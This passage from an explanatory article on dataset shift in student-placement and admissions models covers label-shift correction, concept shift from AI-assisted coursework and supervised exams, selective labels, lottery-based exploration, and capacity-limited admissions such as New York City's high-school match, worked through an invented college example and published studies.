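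The algorithm takes about 26 rounds to come within half a percentage point because ready and unready students' scores overlap so much. Saerens and colleagues needed at most five rounds on artificial data, with a classifier that was right about 90% of the time. They warned that the algorithm could in principle stop at the wrong answer. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar later proved in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) that the likelihood it maximizes has no local maximum lower than the global one.

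Both methods give 40% in the three-band example because the cohort matches the assumption exactly, but they differ on real samples. Saerens and colleagues trained a classifier on equal numbers of two classes and tested it on data where one class made up 10%. Expectation-maximisation estimated that share at 14.7% on average, and the confusion-matrix method at 18.1%.

### Weak classifiers and small cohorts

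Black box estimation divides by the gap between the rule's two rates, which is 0.304 at the invented college. Any error in the share of pass forecasts therefore more than triples in the estimated base rate. If the rule had forecast a pass for 60% of ready students and 55% of unready ones, the gap would be 0.05, and an error of one percentage point would become 20. With no gap, the equation has no unique solution. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) states the general condition that the groups' feature distributions must be linearly independent. For two groups, this means that their score distributions must differ. Lipton and colleagues' algorithm makes no correction when the confusion matrix comes too close to breaking this condition.

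Even the college's rule gives a rough estimate. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new students, the estimate of 40% has a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points from chance alone, so a 95% range runs from roughly 25% to 55%. The corrected placements would be the same at 55% as at 40%, but at 25% High scorers would have only a 52% chance of passing, and the rule would send everyone to a remedial course. With 100 new students, the standard error is about 17 points, and the estimate is nearly useless for setting placements.

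Saerens and colleagues report results that seem more encouraging, but they are averages over ten runs. When the new data were cut from 1,000 cases to 100, the average estimate moved only from 22.0% to 22.7%, against a true 20%. Single estimates can vary widely even when their average is steady, and a college gets only one run. The classifier in the study also separated the groups far better than three score bands do.

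### Poor calibration

Expectation-maximisation averages predicted chances, so those chances must be calibrated. Suppose the college's model had predicted an average 70% chance of passing for the old cohort, when 63.5% passed. The algorithm would then estimate a rise in readiness for a new cohort identical to the old one, even though no rise had happened. Alexandari and colleagues reduce this problem by using the model's average prediction on held-out old data, here 70%, as the old base rate. They also recalibrate the model first, with a separate adjustment for each outcome.

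In simulations of severe label shift on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, expectation-maximisation with raw probabilities and 8,000 images had nearly nine times the squared error of the better version of black box estimation. With recalibrated probabilities, it had about a fifth of the error of black box estimation. Recalibration also helped with a model that grades eye disease from photographs. The model's source data had 73% healthy eyes, and the test samples had 50%. Correction without recalibration raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points, and correction after recalibration raised it by 3.8 to 4.7.

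Recalibration doesn't always fix a bad model. Moreo simulated label shift on ten datasets and scored each method by its squared calibration error, multiplied by 100. On a dataset about yeast, expectation-maximisation with logistic regression had an error of 1.3, compared with 4.0 for an ordinary calibration fitted to the old data. With naive Bayes, which is known for poor calibration, expectation-maximisation had an error of 35.1, compared with 11.8 for the ordinary calibration, and recalibrating the classifier first made no difference.

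In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) propose a newer method that places weaker requirements on the classifier's probabilities. They first count the cases where the classifier is most confident, then work through the rest from most to least confident, updating the base rate after each. They report that the method consistently beat expectation-maximisation on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits. It assumes that the classifier is highly confident, and right, about most cases, which is reasonable for digits but not for the invented college, whose most confident forecast is an 85% chance.

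### When the scores or the labels mean something else

Suppose instead that readiness had not fallen and the college had bought a harder test. The new test could produce the same mix of scores, with 37% of entrants in the Low band. Both methods would still give a base rate of 40%, and the college would send hundreds of ready students to remedial courses. The check on the mix of scores would not detect the error. Only someone who knew about the new test could prevent it.

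The set of labels can also change. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) examines groups of patients whose tumours had been classified under different standards, one of which had no category for a certain subtype. The procedures tested for estimating base rates and detecting shifts did not reveal the missing category, so researchers had to learn of it from the documentation.

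Applying the correction to the wrong kind of shift is also risky. Moreo imitated covariate shift by training classifiers on one set of online reviews and testing them on mixtures of that set and another. Versions of expectation-maximisation did worse than other methods in this test.

### How much the correction gains

Saerens and colleagues trained neural networks on three medical datasets with equal numbers in each class, then tested them on data split 20% to 80% between the classes.

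| Dataset | Accuracy, uncorrected | Corrected by expectation-maximisation | Corrected with the true base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

The gains for diabetes and liver disorders are large, but always predicting the more common class would have been right 80% of the time. Much of the improvement probably came from predicting that class more often. The breast-cancer model had less room to improve because its features already separated the classes well. Correction can also slightly reduce accuracy when nothing has changed, as it did on the artificial data, from 87.0% to 86.9%. Saerens and colleagues recommend correcting only after a statistical test finds a shift.

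Recent results are more modest. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) simulated label shift on five text datasets and applied expectation-maximisation to Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to whatever options a user supplies. Jev has no training base rate for a user's task, so they used its average prediction on unlabeled examples instead. The correction lowered calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, where the errors before any shift had been 9.5 and 27.9 points. It had no statistically significant effect on the other three datasets. Recalibrating on labeled examples reduced the error much further.

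A college could collect a few labels by letting a random sample of entrants take the standard course whatever their scores. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) similarly uses a pilot group of patients with known outcomes. It adds one constant to the logarithm of every patient's odds, chosen so that the average prediction in the pilot matches the observed rate. At the invented college, the constant would be about −0.96, the logarithm of 0.38. The college would have to wait a term for the results, and by then it would have placed the rest of the cohort.

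## Concept shift: the same score comes to mean something else

Importance weighting works only if the pass rate at each score stays the same, and base-rate estimation works only if ready and unready students keep scoring as they did before. Under concept shift, a change in P(Y|X), neither condition has to hold. Lee and colleagues define concept shift narrowly, requiring that the mix of features, P(X), stay the same. In practice P(X) and P(Y|X) often change together, but the narrow version is the hardest to notice.

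Suppose the invented college's maths department replaces the standard course's take-home final with a supervised exam. The placement test stays the same, and the next 1,000 entrants fall into the three bands exactly as the old cohort did, but fewer of them can pass the course.

| Score band | Entrants, both cohorts | Old pass rate | New pass rate | New entrants who would pass | Correct forecasts, new cohort |
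|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 300 | 40% | 30% | 90 | 210 |
| Middle | 400 | 65% | 50% | 200 | 200 |
| High | 300 | 85% | 80% | 240 | 240 |
| All | 1,000 | 63.5% | 53% | 530 | 650 |

The rule's accuracy falls to 65.0%, almost the same as the 65.5% it had after the neighbouring college closed. Then, however, the rule still placed every band correctly under the 60% cut-off. Now the Middle band's pass rate is 50%, so by the college's standard its 400 students belong in the remedial course. The rule still sends them to the standard course because it relies on records in which the band's pass rate is 65%.

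The college can't detect this shift from the new students' scores, so it has to wait for their exam results. Each band has the same share of entrants as before, so every importance weight is 1, and a classifier trained to tell old students from new ones does no better than chance. The rule still forecasts a pass for 70% of entrants, so black box estimation returns the old base rate of 63.5%, although the true rate is now 53%.

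Even then, accuracy is a poor guide. Moving the Middle band to the remedial course would leave accuracy at 65.0%, because half the band would pass the standard course, so predicting that they all pass or that they all fail is right for half of them. The number of failures is more informative. Of the 700 students in the standard course, 260 would now fail, up from 185. Moving the Middle band would cut that to 60 but raise the number of under-placed students from 90 to 290.

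### Why a score changes its meaning

Sometimes the same score comes to reflect different knowledge. If the college buys a harder placement test, a student has to know more to reach 61, and the pass rate among students who score 61 goes up. A new school curriculum can lower that rate, for instance if schools stop teaching a topic that the course requires but the test doesn't cover.

Grade inflation also pushes it down, because a given grade comes to represent less knowledge. This matters to colleges that use high-school grades for placement. *UT Researcher Warns Grade Inflation Hurts Students’ Long-Term Academic and Career Outcomes* (Faatin, 2026) reports on a talk by the economist Jeffrey Denning. He argued that grade inflation extends beyond colleges, citing a study he co-wrote on school grades in Los Angeles and Maryland.

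Lost schooling during the pandemic is a less clear case of concept shift. If the placement test measured everything pupils missed, their scores would fall, but a given score would mean the same as before. Its meaning changes only if pupils also lost something the test does not measure, such as practice at studying for exams. In that case, the underlying problem is that the model lacks a variable.

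The course can change too, as it did at the invented college. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) cites a real course, with 1,066 students over five years, where a supervised exam replaced a take-home exam that allowed AI. The failure rate was between 2.1% and 5.7% from 2021 to 2024 and rose to 18.4% in 2025. The content, grading standards and examiner stayed the same, but the researchers who studied the course call the result an association, because other things changed at the same time. A model trained on the first four years would have predicted very few failures in 2025.

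### What unsupervised work measures now

An unsupervised score measures what a student can produce with whatever help is available. This was a problem for placement before chatbots. The University of Alaska Fairbanks compared the same students' scores on unsupervised and supervised sittings of its maths placement test and found large differences. It has required supervision since spring 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released.

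The best causal evidence about AI comes from a randomised trial in Türkiye, which *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* also cites. Nearly 1,000 secondary-school pupils practised maths problems and then sat an exam without help. Pupils with unguided access to GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group in practice and about 17% worse in the exam. A tutoring version with safeguards raised practice scores even more without lowering exam scores. So a good practice score predicted a different exam result depending on which tool, if any, the pupil had used. A college that looked only at practice scores would not know what each pupil had used.

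A case at Brown University shows how weak the link between supervised and unsupervised scores can be. An economics professor set a take-home midterm in spring 2026 and, after unusually high scores, made the final supervised. Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, analysed the scores of the 59 students who finished the course. The average fell from 95.7 on the midterm to 48.8 on the final. If everyone had dropped by about the same amount, the midterm would still have ranked the students correctly, and anyone using it for placement could have raised the cut-off. But the correlation between the two scores was only 0.06. The correlation between unsupervised and supervised scores was 0.59 in an earlier study of roughly 2,000 students, from before AI assistants were widely available.

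Topaz and Bahl simulated classes in which both exams measured the same proficiency, allowing for factors such as anxiety and a harder final, and got correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.7. They stress that the scores cannot prove cheating, since a final on substantially different material could also have removed the correlation. The data also come from a single course and leave out 27 students who dropped it or skipped the final.

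A longer series comes from a Purdue University programming course that had the same instructor throughout. Racovan, May and colleagues (2026), in *Argus*, scored students' homework for signs of AI use, such as language features the course had not taught and large blocks of code that appeared all at once. They compared these scores with results on supervised exams.

| Spring term | Correlation between signs of AI use and exam scores |
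|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.16 |
| 2022 and 2023 | near zero |
| 2024 | −0.24 |
| 2025 | −0.45 |
| 2026 | −0.54 |

In 2026, staff reviewed students' work by hand and flagged 267 of 584 students for AI use. Flagged students averaged 61.9% on the exams, and the others averaged 73.5%. Relying on AI may have kept students from learning, or weaker students may have been more inclined to use it. In either case, if AI improves the homework of students who later do badly in exams, homework marks become a worse predictor of exam results.

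*Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (Wang, Xia and Ye, 2025) found that homework still partly predicted exam results in a business calculus course, but the relationship collapsed in more advanced courses. Handwritten homework was no more reliable than online homework. The classes were small, though, and the study had no data from before AI tools to compare with.

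### Grades after ChatGPT

AI can push a placement model's errors in either direction. If it raises scores on unsupervised work that a college uses as features, fewer students with a given score will pass, and the college will over-place. If it makes the course itself easier to pass, more students with a given score will pass, and relying on old records will lead to under-placement as judged by pass rates, though the students may not have learned more.

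There is some evidence that college grades have risen for this reason. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, studied 507,076 enrolments in 319 courses at a Texas university. After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in a course made up entirely of writing and coding tasks than in one with none. Such tasks made up 24% of the average course, which implies a rise of about three points. The increase was concentrated in courses where homework counted for more of the grade, as one would expect if students were using AI to do some of their homework.

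A label that records only whether a student passed would change if fewer students failed, but not if more of them earned As. *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity* (Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd, 2026) compares courses at an Israeli university that relied on work open to AI use with courses that hardly did. AI availability raised grades by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100, mostly among the lowest grades, and cut the chance of failing by about 30%.

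In *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical, pointing out that the Israeli estimates lose statistical significance in the strictest comparisons. At their own Midwestern university, they estimated an effect on grades of 0.01 to 0.07 points on a four-point scale, depending on how they modelled the pandemic, and detected no change in failure rates. Courses had also come to rely less on unsupervised work since the pandemic, which may have limited the effect.

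Their most relevant analysis for placement uses the SAT, a supervised admissions test. Before the pandemic, students who scored 100 points higher on the SAT averaged about 0.21 more grade points in the same course. That relationship has since weakened overall, but no more in courses that rely on unsupervised work than in others. The researchers can rule out an extra decline in those courses of more than about a sixth. This makes AI an unlikely cause of the weakening, though a university policy that made test scores optional for applicants complicates the comparison. The analysis would also miss a change that raised grades equally at every SAT score, and it does not apply to scores that students earn without supervision.

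### How far back the records should go

A college that suspects concept shift could throw away its oldest records, but it would then have fewer to learn from. Yao and colleagues studied this trade-off, first with artificial data. They generated 50 periods of 5,000 cases each, trained a logistic regression on the periods just before the last one, and tested it on the last. Then they added earlier and earlier periods to the training data.

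They did this under four scenarios. With no shift, older data helped slightly at first and then made no difference. With covariate shift alone, performance also stayed flat. With concept shift alone, AUC held steady for a while and then fell consistently as they added older periods. With both kinds of shift, it also fell, but less steeply.

Yao and colleagues also scored the size of each shift and estimated how much AUC changed with a one-unit rise in that score. For concept shift, the change was −0.404 when it was the only shift and −0.665 when covariate shift was also present (p < 0.001 for both). For covariate shift, the corresponding changes were −0.0001 and −0.021, neither statistically significant. The simulation favored a small effect for covariate shift because the model had the same form as the process that generated the data, and such a model can cope with a changed mix of cases.

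The researchers then trained models to predict whether a student would re-enrol the following autumn, using data on 1,307,789 students who entered 23 community colleges in a southern US state between 2010 and 2021. For each college, they trained models on sets of records that all ended in 2020 but went back progressively further, and tested them on the 2021 entrants.

Adding older data made little difference at some colleges and brought a steady but modest improvement at others. At the rest, performance improved at first and then got worse as the oldest records were added.

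To measure concept shift in real data, Yao and colleagues needed each student's chance of re-enrolling. This is unknown, so they estimated it with the nearest-neighbour method and compared the estimates for the training and test cohorts. They then subtracted the part of the difference that covariate shift could explain.

Across the full sample, neither concept shift nor covariate shift had a statistically significant effect on AUC. The researchers suspected that chance variation in small training sets was hiding the effect, so they split the training sets into thirds by size. In the largest third, the coefficient for concept shift was −0.541 (p = 0.003). Covariate shift had small effects in the largest and smallest thirds. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers made the split only after finding no significant effect in the full sample, so the result is weaker evidence than a full-sample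 result would be. The 2021 entrants also started college during the pandemic, so older records may have looked more out of date than they would in a normal year.

In the larger training sets, the term for the two shifts occurring together was positive. In a model of AUC, that would normally mean the two together did less harm than the sum of their separate effects. This would also fit the simulation, where performance fell less when both were present. Puzzlingly, Yao and colleagues interpret the positive term as compounded damage.

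The size of the record could matter at the invented college. After a year of supervised exams, it has results for 400 new Middle scorers, half of whom passed. These results alone give a pass rate of 50%, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Adding older cohorts makes the estimate steadier but moves it away from the true pass rate for new students. One old cohort raises the estimate to 57.5%, and two raise it to 60%, which puts the band back in the standard course.

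The choice is closer for a college with only 20 Middle scorers a year. Its new records alone have a standard error of about 11 points. Adding one old cohort introduces a bias of 7.5 points but cuts the standard error to just under 8, so the typical error is slightly lower than with the new records alone. The right number of years therefore depends on how many students the college has and how much has changed. Yao and colleagues say they cannot yet identify when older data stops helping.

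### When the shift is larger for some groups

Concept shift can also affect some students more than others. Suppose half of the college's Middle scorers are recent school-leavers, whose pass rate is still 65%, and half are older entrants, whose pass rate has dropped to 35%. The band's new average is 50%, which is 15 points too low for the recent school-leavers and 15 points too high for the older entrants.

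Yao and colleagues simulated a concept shift that affected only one of two groups. Adding older data made the model worse for the group that had changed and better for the unchanged group, because the extra records moved the model towards the pattern that still held for the unchanged group. Covariate shift in one group had no such effect. When they gave the simulated people two characteristics, each with its own shift, the gaps between groups tended to shrink if the shifts went in the same direction and grow if they went in opposite directions.

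In the community colleges, the study compared four groups defined by gender and by whether students were Black, Hispanic or American Indian. AUC differed more between groups where concept shift differed more (coefficient 0.556, p = 0.002). Differences in covariate shift had no detectable effect (0.006, p = 0.916). No group had the worst predictions everywhere, so a college cannot assume it knows in advance which students its model will predict worst for.

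### Models that age at different speeds

The choice of model also affects how long its predictions stay accurate. Lee and colleagues measured this effect by testing software that predicts pupils' answers, using data from the training year and from later years. They repeated each test with ten samples from every school year, and they left out summer work and rarely assigned problem sets to keep the material comparable.

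Lee and colleagues tested five models. BKT estimates whether a pupil has mastered each skill, and PFA counts the pupil's past right and wrong answers. The other three are neural networks. DKT processes a pupil's answers in order, while the two SAKT models use attention, a method for giving more weight to the earlier answers that matter most. One SAKT model takes skills as input and the other individual exercises. The table gives the straight-line trends they fitted to the results.

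| Model | Adjustable numbers | AUC in the training year | AUC lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| BKT | 2,012 | 0.842 | 0.010 |
| PFA | 1,208 | 0.729 | 0.015 |
| DKT | 734,026 | 0.743 | 0.020 |
| SAKT, skills | 262,982 | 0.879 | 0.028 |
| SAKT, exercises | 12,400,658 | 0.921 | 0.049 |

The exercise-based SAKT model is clearly the best in its own year, but on these trends BKT overtakes it after about two years. Testing models only on data from the same year would therefore favor the one whose performance fell fastest. Size does not fully explain the difference, since DKT is larger than the skills-based SAKT model and its performance fell less. Lee and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, which may pick up long-range patterns in one year's curriculum that do not hold in the next. They suggest complex models for colleges and schools that can retrain every two or three years, and simpler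 ones for those that cannot.

The paper attributes the losses to concept shift, but its design cannot establish that. The number of pupils in the data fell from 437,500 in 2020–21 to 50,896 in 2023–24, and the share of correct answers fell from 69.7% to 66.0%. The pupils who stayed on the platform may have differed from those who left, so covariate shift or label shift could account for part of the losses.

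### Why AUC can miss a bad placement

Both studies rely mainly on AUC, which depends only on the order in which a model ranks people. If every student's chance of passing fell by half, a model that kept predicting the old chances could be wrong about every student's chance and still rank the students in the right order.

At the invented college, the three bands have an AUC of 0.704 for the old cohort. After the switch to a supervised final, AUC rises slightly to 0.711, although the rule now puts 400 students in the wrong course. With the label-shift intake, AUC stays at exactly 0.704 because each group's scores are distributed as before, but accuracy falls to about 62%.

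Yao and colleagues chose AUC because they were comparing many training periods, and no single cut-off would have been meaningful for all of them. But a college's AUC could have stayed flat as they added older data even if its predicted chances were far too high or too low to compare with a fixed cut-off.

Lee and colleagues also reported log loss, which penalises a model for giving a low chance to what happened and so depends on the predicted chances themselves. It got worse as the models aged, for all five, and by far the most for the exercise-based SAKT model. Otoo-Arthur (2026), in *A Time-Synchronous Prequential Evaluation Framework for Next-Week Student Disengagement Prediction*, recommends judging early-warning systems by their calibration and their results at the chosen threshold, as well as by how well they rank students. The simplest calibration check for the invented college is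 to compare predicted and actual pass rates in each band. In the Middle band, the rule predicted that 65% would pass, and 50% did.

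## Records shaped by earlier decisions and earlier applicants

A college can compare predicted and actual pass rates in every band only if students from every band take the course. The invented college could do this because it once let all 1,000 entrants into the standard course. If it had always sent Low scorers to the remedial course instead, it would know that 65% of Middle scorers and 85% of High scorers passed, but it would not have the 40% figure for Low scorers.

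Researchers call this problem selective labels. An institution learns outcomes only for people whom an earlier decision let through, so a bank never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core difficulty as judging a new system on data collected under the system it is supposed to improve. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists student placement among the affected fields, citing the seven-college trial by Bergman and colleagues.

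A model will fill the blank by extrapolating, and the estimate depends on the type of model. A straight line through 85% and 65% gives the Low band 45%, a logistic regression gives it 38%, and the nearest-neighbour method gives it the Middle band's 65%. The first two estimates would keep Low scorers in the remedial course, and the third would send all 300 to the standard one. The college has no results that could show which estimate is right.

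Testing on held-out records doesn't help, because such a test measures error only among the people let through, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out. The rule predicts that all 700 Middle and High scorers will pass, and 515 of them do, so the college would report an accuracy of 73.6%. Accuracy for the whole cohort is 69.5%, and the 300 students missing from the records include all 120 whom the rule under-places.

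### When advisers make exceptions

Real records often contain a few exceptions. Suppose advisers interviewed the 300 Low scorers and let 30 of them into the standard course, where 21 passed. The record shows a 70% pass rate for Low scorers, but the advisers presumably picked students who seemed strong for reasons nobody wrote down. If the other 270 had taken the course, anywhere from none to all of them might have passed it. The college can be sure only that between 21 and 291 of the 300 (7% to 97%) would have passed.

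*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also gets only partial answers when the decision-maker saw facts outside the record. It gets a single answer only by assuming that selection was unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded features, and that everyone had some chance of selection.

Differences between advisers can narrow the range. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea. Suppose the college randomly assigns 150 Low scorers to a strict adviser and 150 to a lenient one. The strict adviser lets in 15, of whom 11 pass, and the lenient one lets in 75, of whom 38 pass. If the lenient adviser accepts everyone the strict one would have accepted, the extra 60 students account for 27 passes, a rate of 45%. The comparison can't show how students whom both advisers would have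 turned away would have done.

### Why retraining does not fill the gap

Retraining the model every year would not fix the problem, because each cohort adds 700 results, all from Middle and High scorers. After ten years the college has 7,000 results and none from a Low scorer. Its estimate for the Low band is still a guess, even though its estimate for the Middle band has become very precise.

Importance weighting can't help, since there are no Low scorers' results to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for sample selection often fail here even when the record omits no relevant facts. They suggest drawing on experts' past decisions where those decisions are consistent. This approach is only as good as the experts' judgement. If advisers had always sent Low scorers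 to the remedial course out of habit, the college would be treating that habit as evidence that the placements were right.

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) proved in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* that refitting a model to records shaped by earlier decisions can preserve a bad rule. They score a rule by adding 1 − c for each person it lets through who succeeds and subtracting c for each who fails, where c is the cut-off. People turned away count as zero. With a cut-off of 60%, each success adds 0.4 and each failure subtracts 0.6.

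Suppose new tutoring has raised Low scorers' chance of passing to 65%, but the college does not know it. Its current rule scores

400 × (0.65 − 0.60) + 300 × (0.85 − 0.60) = 20 + 75 = 95

Letting in Low scorers as well would add 300 × (0.65 − 0.60) = 15, for a total of 110. But both rules score 95 on the college's own records, because none of those records belongs to a Low scorer. A search for the best-scoring rule can therefore return the old one, no matter how many years of data it uses.

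Over-placement mistakes don't last as long. If the college wrongly let in students from a score band with a 40% pass rate, it would see the failures at the end of term and could change the rule. Retraining under a fixed cut-off can therefore correct over-placement but not under-placement.

### Letting in a few students by lottery

Kilbertus and colleagues recommend replacing the fixed cut-off with a partly random rule, so that every kind of applicant has some chance of being accepted. The invented college could hold a lottery each year that puts 10% of Low scorers, or 30 students, into the standard course. At the original pass rate of 40%, about 12 would pass. Unlike the advisers' picks, these students would be a random sample of Low scorers, so their pass rate would be an unbiased estimate of the rate for the whole band.

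The estimate's standard error is about 9 percentage points after one year and 4.5 after four. After four years, the college could clearly tell a 40% band from one at the 60% cut-off. If the lottery took only 2%, the share in one proposal for the University of California, San Diego, the college would get six results a year, and the standard error after one year would be 20 points.

To estimate anything about the whole cohort, the college has to give each lottery student a weight of 10, because each represents ten Low scorers. The 700 Middle and High scorers each have a weight of 1. By the formula for effective sample size, the 730 results are then about as informative as 270 equally weighted ones.

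The lottery would also lead about 18 of the 30 students to fail a course that the rule would have kept them out of, while 12 would skip a remedial course they did not need. On Kilbertus and colleagues' scoring, the college loses 30 × 0.2 = 6 points a year out of 95. If tutoring had raised the band's pass rate to 65%, the college would lose no points by running the lottery and would eventually arrive at a rule worth 15 points more. The college could reduce the number of failures by restricting the lottery to students just below the cut-off, but it would learn nothing about those further below it.

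### When places are limited

So far the college has had room for everyone who met its cut-off. But many programmes have a fixed number of places, and applicants want to know whether they will get one. An applicant who looks up whether past applicants with similar grades were admitted is doing a kind of similarity placement, with admission as the label.

Suppose the standard course has 500 places and the college fills them from the highest score down. In the old cohort, all 300 High scorers and the top 200 of the 400 Middle scorers get in. The cohort that arrives after the neighbouring college closes has only 150 High scorers and 350 Middle scorers, so every Middle scorer gets in. A student near the bottom of the Middle band would be rejected one year and accepted the next, with the same score under the same rule.

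This is concept shift because the chance of admission at a given score has changed, even though the cause is a change in who applied. Dong, Garg and Dean (*Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, 2026) define two measures of how much a rule's decisions depend on the other applicants. Instability is the largest number of existing applicants whose decisions can change when one more person applies. Variability is the number of different admitted applicants who could lose their place to a newcomer, depending on who the newcomer is.

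Take a programme with two places and three applicants:

| Applicant | English | Maths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Ben | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Cal | 60 | 55 | 115 |

If the programme ranks applicants by total score, it admits Ana and Ben. Any single newcomer who gets in displaces Ben, so instability and variability are both 1.

Now suppose the programme gives one place to the applicant with the best English score and the other to the remaining applicant with the best maths score. It still admits Ana and Ben. But a newcomer with 95 in English and 30 in maths would displace Ana, and one with 30 in English and 95 in maths would displace Ben. Instability is still 1, because each newcomer changes only one decision, but variability is 2.

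Instability can be higher when a programme wants applicants who complement one another. Dong and colleagues describe a music department that wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists but has run out of cellists, so it fills its last places with bassists. If one more cellist applies, the decisions on three other applicants change, because the department admits the cellist and a violinist it had rejected, and turns away two bassists.

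Dong and colleagues proved that these two numbers limit what a score-based model can represent. A model with a fixed cut-off judges each applicant separately, so it can represent only rules with zero instability, and no rule with limited places has zero instability. A model that ranks this year's applicants by score and fills the places from the top can represent a rule whose instability and variability are both 1, meaning one based on a single ranking, but nothing more complicated. No single ranking can produce the choices in the two-place example. Ben would have to rank above Ana, because he keeps his place and she loses hers when the English specialist applies, but Ana would have to rank above Ben when the maths specialist applies.

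### Predicting admission to New York's high schools

In New York City, students rank the high school programmes they want, and a central algorithm matches each student to at most one of them. Roughly 68,000 eighth graders applied in the 2025–26 cycle, and 58% got an offer from their first choice, according to *The high school hunt* (Zimmer, 2026).

Dong and colleagues used data on 58,500 students and their 107,128 applications from 2021, and on 57,331 students and their 104,501 applications from 2022. The applications were to 199 programmes, all of which turned some applicants away in both years. The programmes fall into four types, all with an instability of 1.

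| Type of programme | Number | How it fills its places | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened or Open | 75 | One ranking; Screened programmes use grades and Open ones do not | 1 |
| Screened or Open, with diversity places | 20 | Two rankings, one of which puts students who qualify for a diversity scheme first | 2 |
| Educational Option | 99 | Three rankings, favouring students with low, middle and high grades | 3 |
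| Educational Option, with diversity places | 5 | Six rankings, one for each combination of grade group and diversity status | 6 |

The researchers wanted to isolate the effect of a change in applicants, but some programmes had also changed their rules between the two years. So they used a simulator that applies the 2022 rules to any set of applicants. It reproduced 98.8% of the real decisions for 2022 and 91.5% of those for 2021. They also used it to apply every type of rule to every programme's applicants, so that differences in popularity could not cause differences between types.

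For each programme and rule, they trained a logistic regression on the 2021 applicants, using features chosen to make the rule easy to learn. They tested it first on 2021 applicants only, then replaced another tenth of the group with 2022 applicants at each step. The model ranked the applicants in each test group and predicted admission for the highest-ranked, one for each place. For comparison, they invented two rules with no limit on places and one with an instability of 5.

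As the share of 2022 applicants grew, accuracy stayed roughly constant for the rules with no limit on places. It fell for the others, and it fell further for more unstable rules. Among the real types, accuracy barely fell for programmes with a single ranking. It fell more for those with higher variability, though programmes with three rankings and six differed little.

The models also got worse at predicting outcomes for the 2021 applicants who remained in the mixtures, even though they had trained on those students, because new competitors had changed some of the outcomes. Under ordinary covariate shift, one student's outcome would not depend on who else was in the data, so that accuracy would stay the same. With simulated applicants, the more variable and unstable rules lost accuracy even when the training and test applicants came from the same distribution, so chance differences in who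 applies can be enough to cause errors.

The good result for single rankings is of limited use to applicants, because the model has to rank this year's applicants against one another, and a student deciding where to apply in the autumn does not know who the others will be. When Dong and colleagues used a fixed cut-off instead, accuracy fell in every case, and grade inflation made the problem especially bad for Screened programmes. By 2022 a majority of students were in the top grade group, so a cut-off learned from 2021 no longer separated those who got in from those who didn't.

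### Simulating the rules instead

Since 2024 the city has shown applicants whether their chance of an offer from each programme is low, medium or high. The city knows most programmes' rules exactly, so it can run them instead of inferring them from past decisions. According to New York City Public Schools' *Chances of an Offer*, economists affiliated with MIT's Blueprint Labs re-ran the previous year's match 1,000 times, slightly changing the pattern of applications each time, and counted how often a student with a given set of characteristics got an offer. "High" means a 99% chance, "medium" about half and "low" 1%. Each run includes a full set of competing applicants, which a model that scores applicants separately cannot take into account.

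The tool gives no prediction for programmes that use auditions or their own assessments, since nobody can simulate those from the data. It also depends on correct inputs. Chalkbeat's *NYC extends high school application deadline after tech glitch* (2024) reported that wrong figures for available places had produced wrong odds for two popular Manhattan schools. The city gave about 1,500 students an extra month to revise their applications.

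The tool also relies on families applying much as they did the year before. The city warned on its page that nobody knew how the tool itself would affect their choices.

Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, simulated what could happen if the city went further and recommended programmes. Students at 240 middle schools that send few pupils to high-performing high schools each got a list of every eligible high-performing programme nearby where they had a "high" chance of admission. If 20% of students followed a recommendation, acceptance rates among students with a "high" chance fell below 80% at 7 of 56 programmes. If half did, that happened at 15. At 20% take-up, the match rate was only 51.6% for students with one such programme within reach, compared with 91.3% for those with five or more.

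The researchers then capped the number of recommendations for each programme and spread them across more eligible students than a cap alone would have reached. This cut the total number of recommendations from 26,325 to 16,175, but the number of students who got into a recommended programme rose from 1,597 to 1,744.

They tried the method with the city in the 2025–26 cycle. Of 444 students whose families got emails with recommendations, 16.4% applied to a recommended programme, compared with 10.5% of 822 control students who applied to one they would have been recommended. Such programmes admitted 5.6% of the emailed group and 3.3% of the control group, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.071). No recommended programme rejected a student from the emailed group. This is weak evidence that the caps work, because only about 73 of those students applied to a recommended programme,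 spread over 15 programmes.

### A placement that confirms itself

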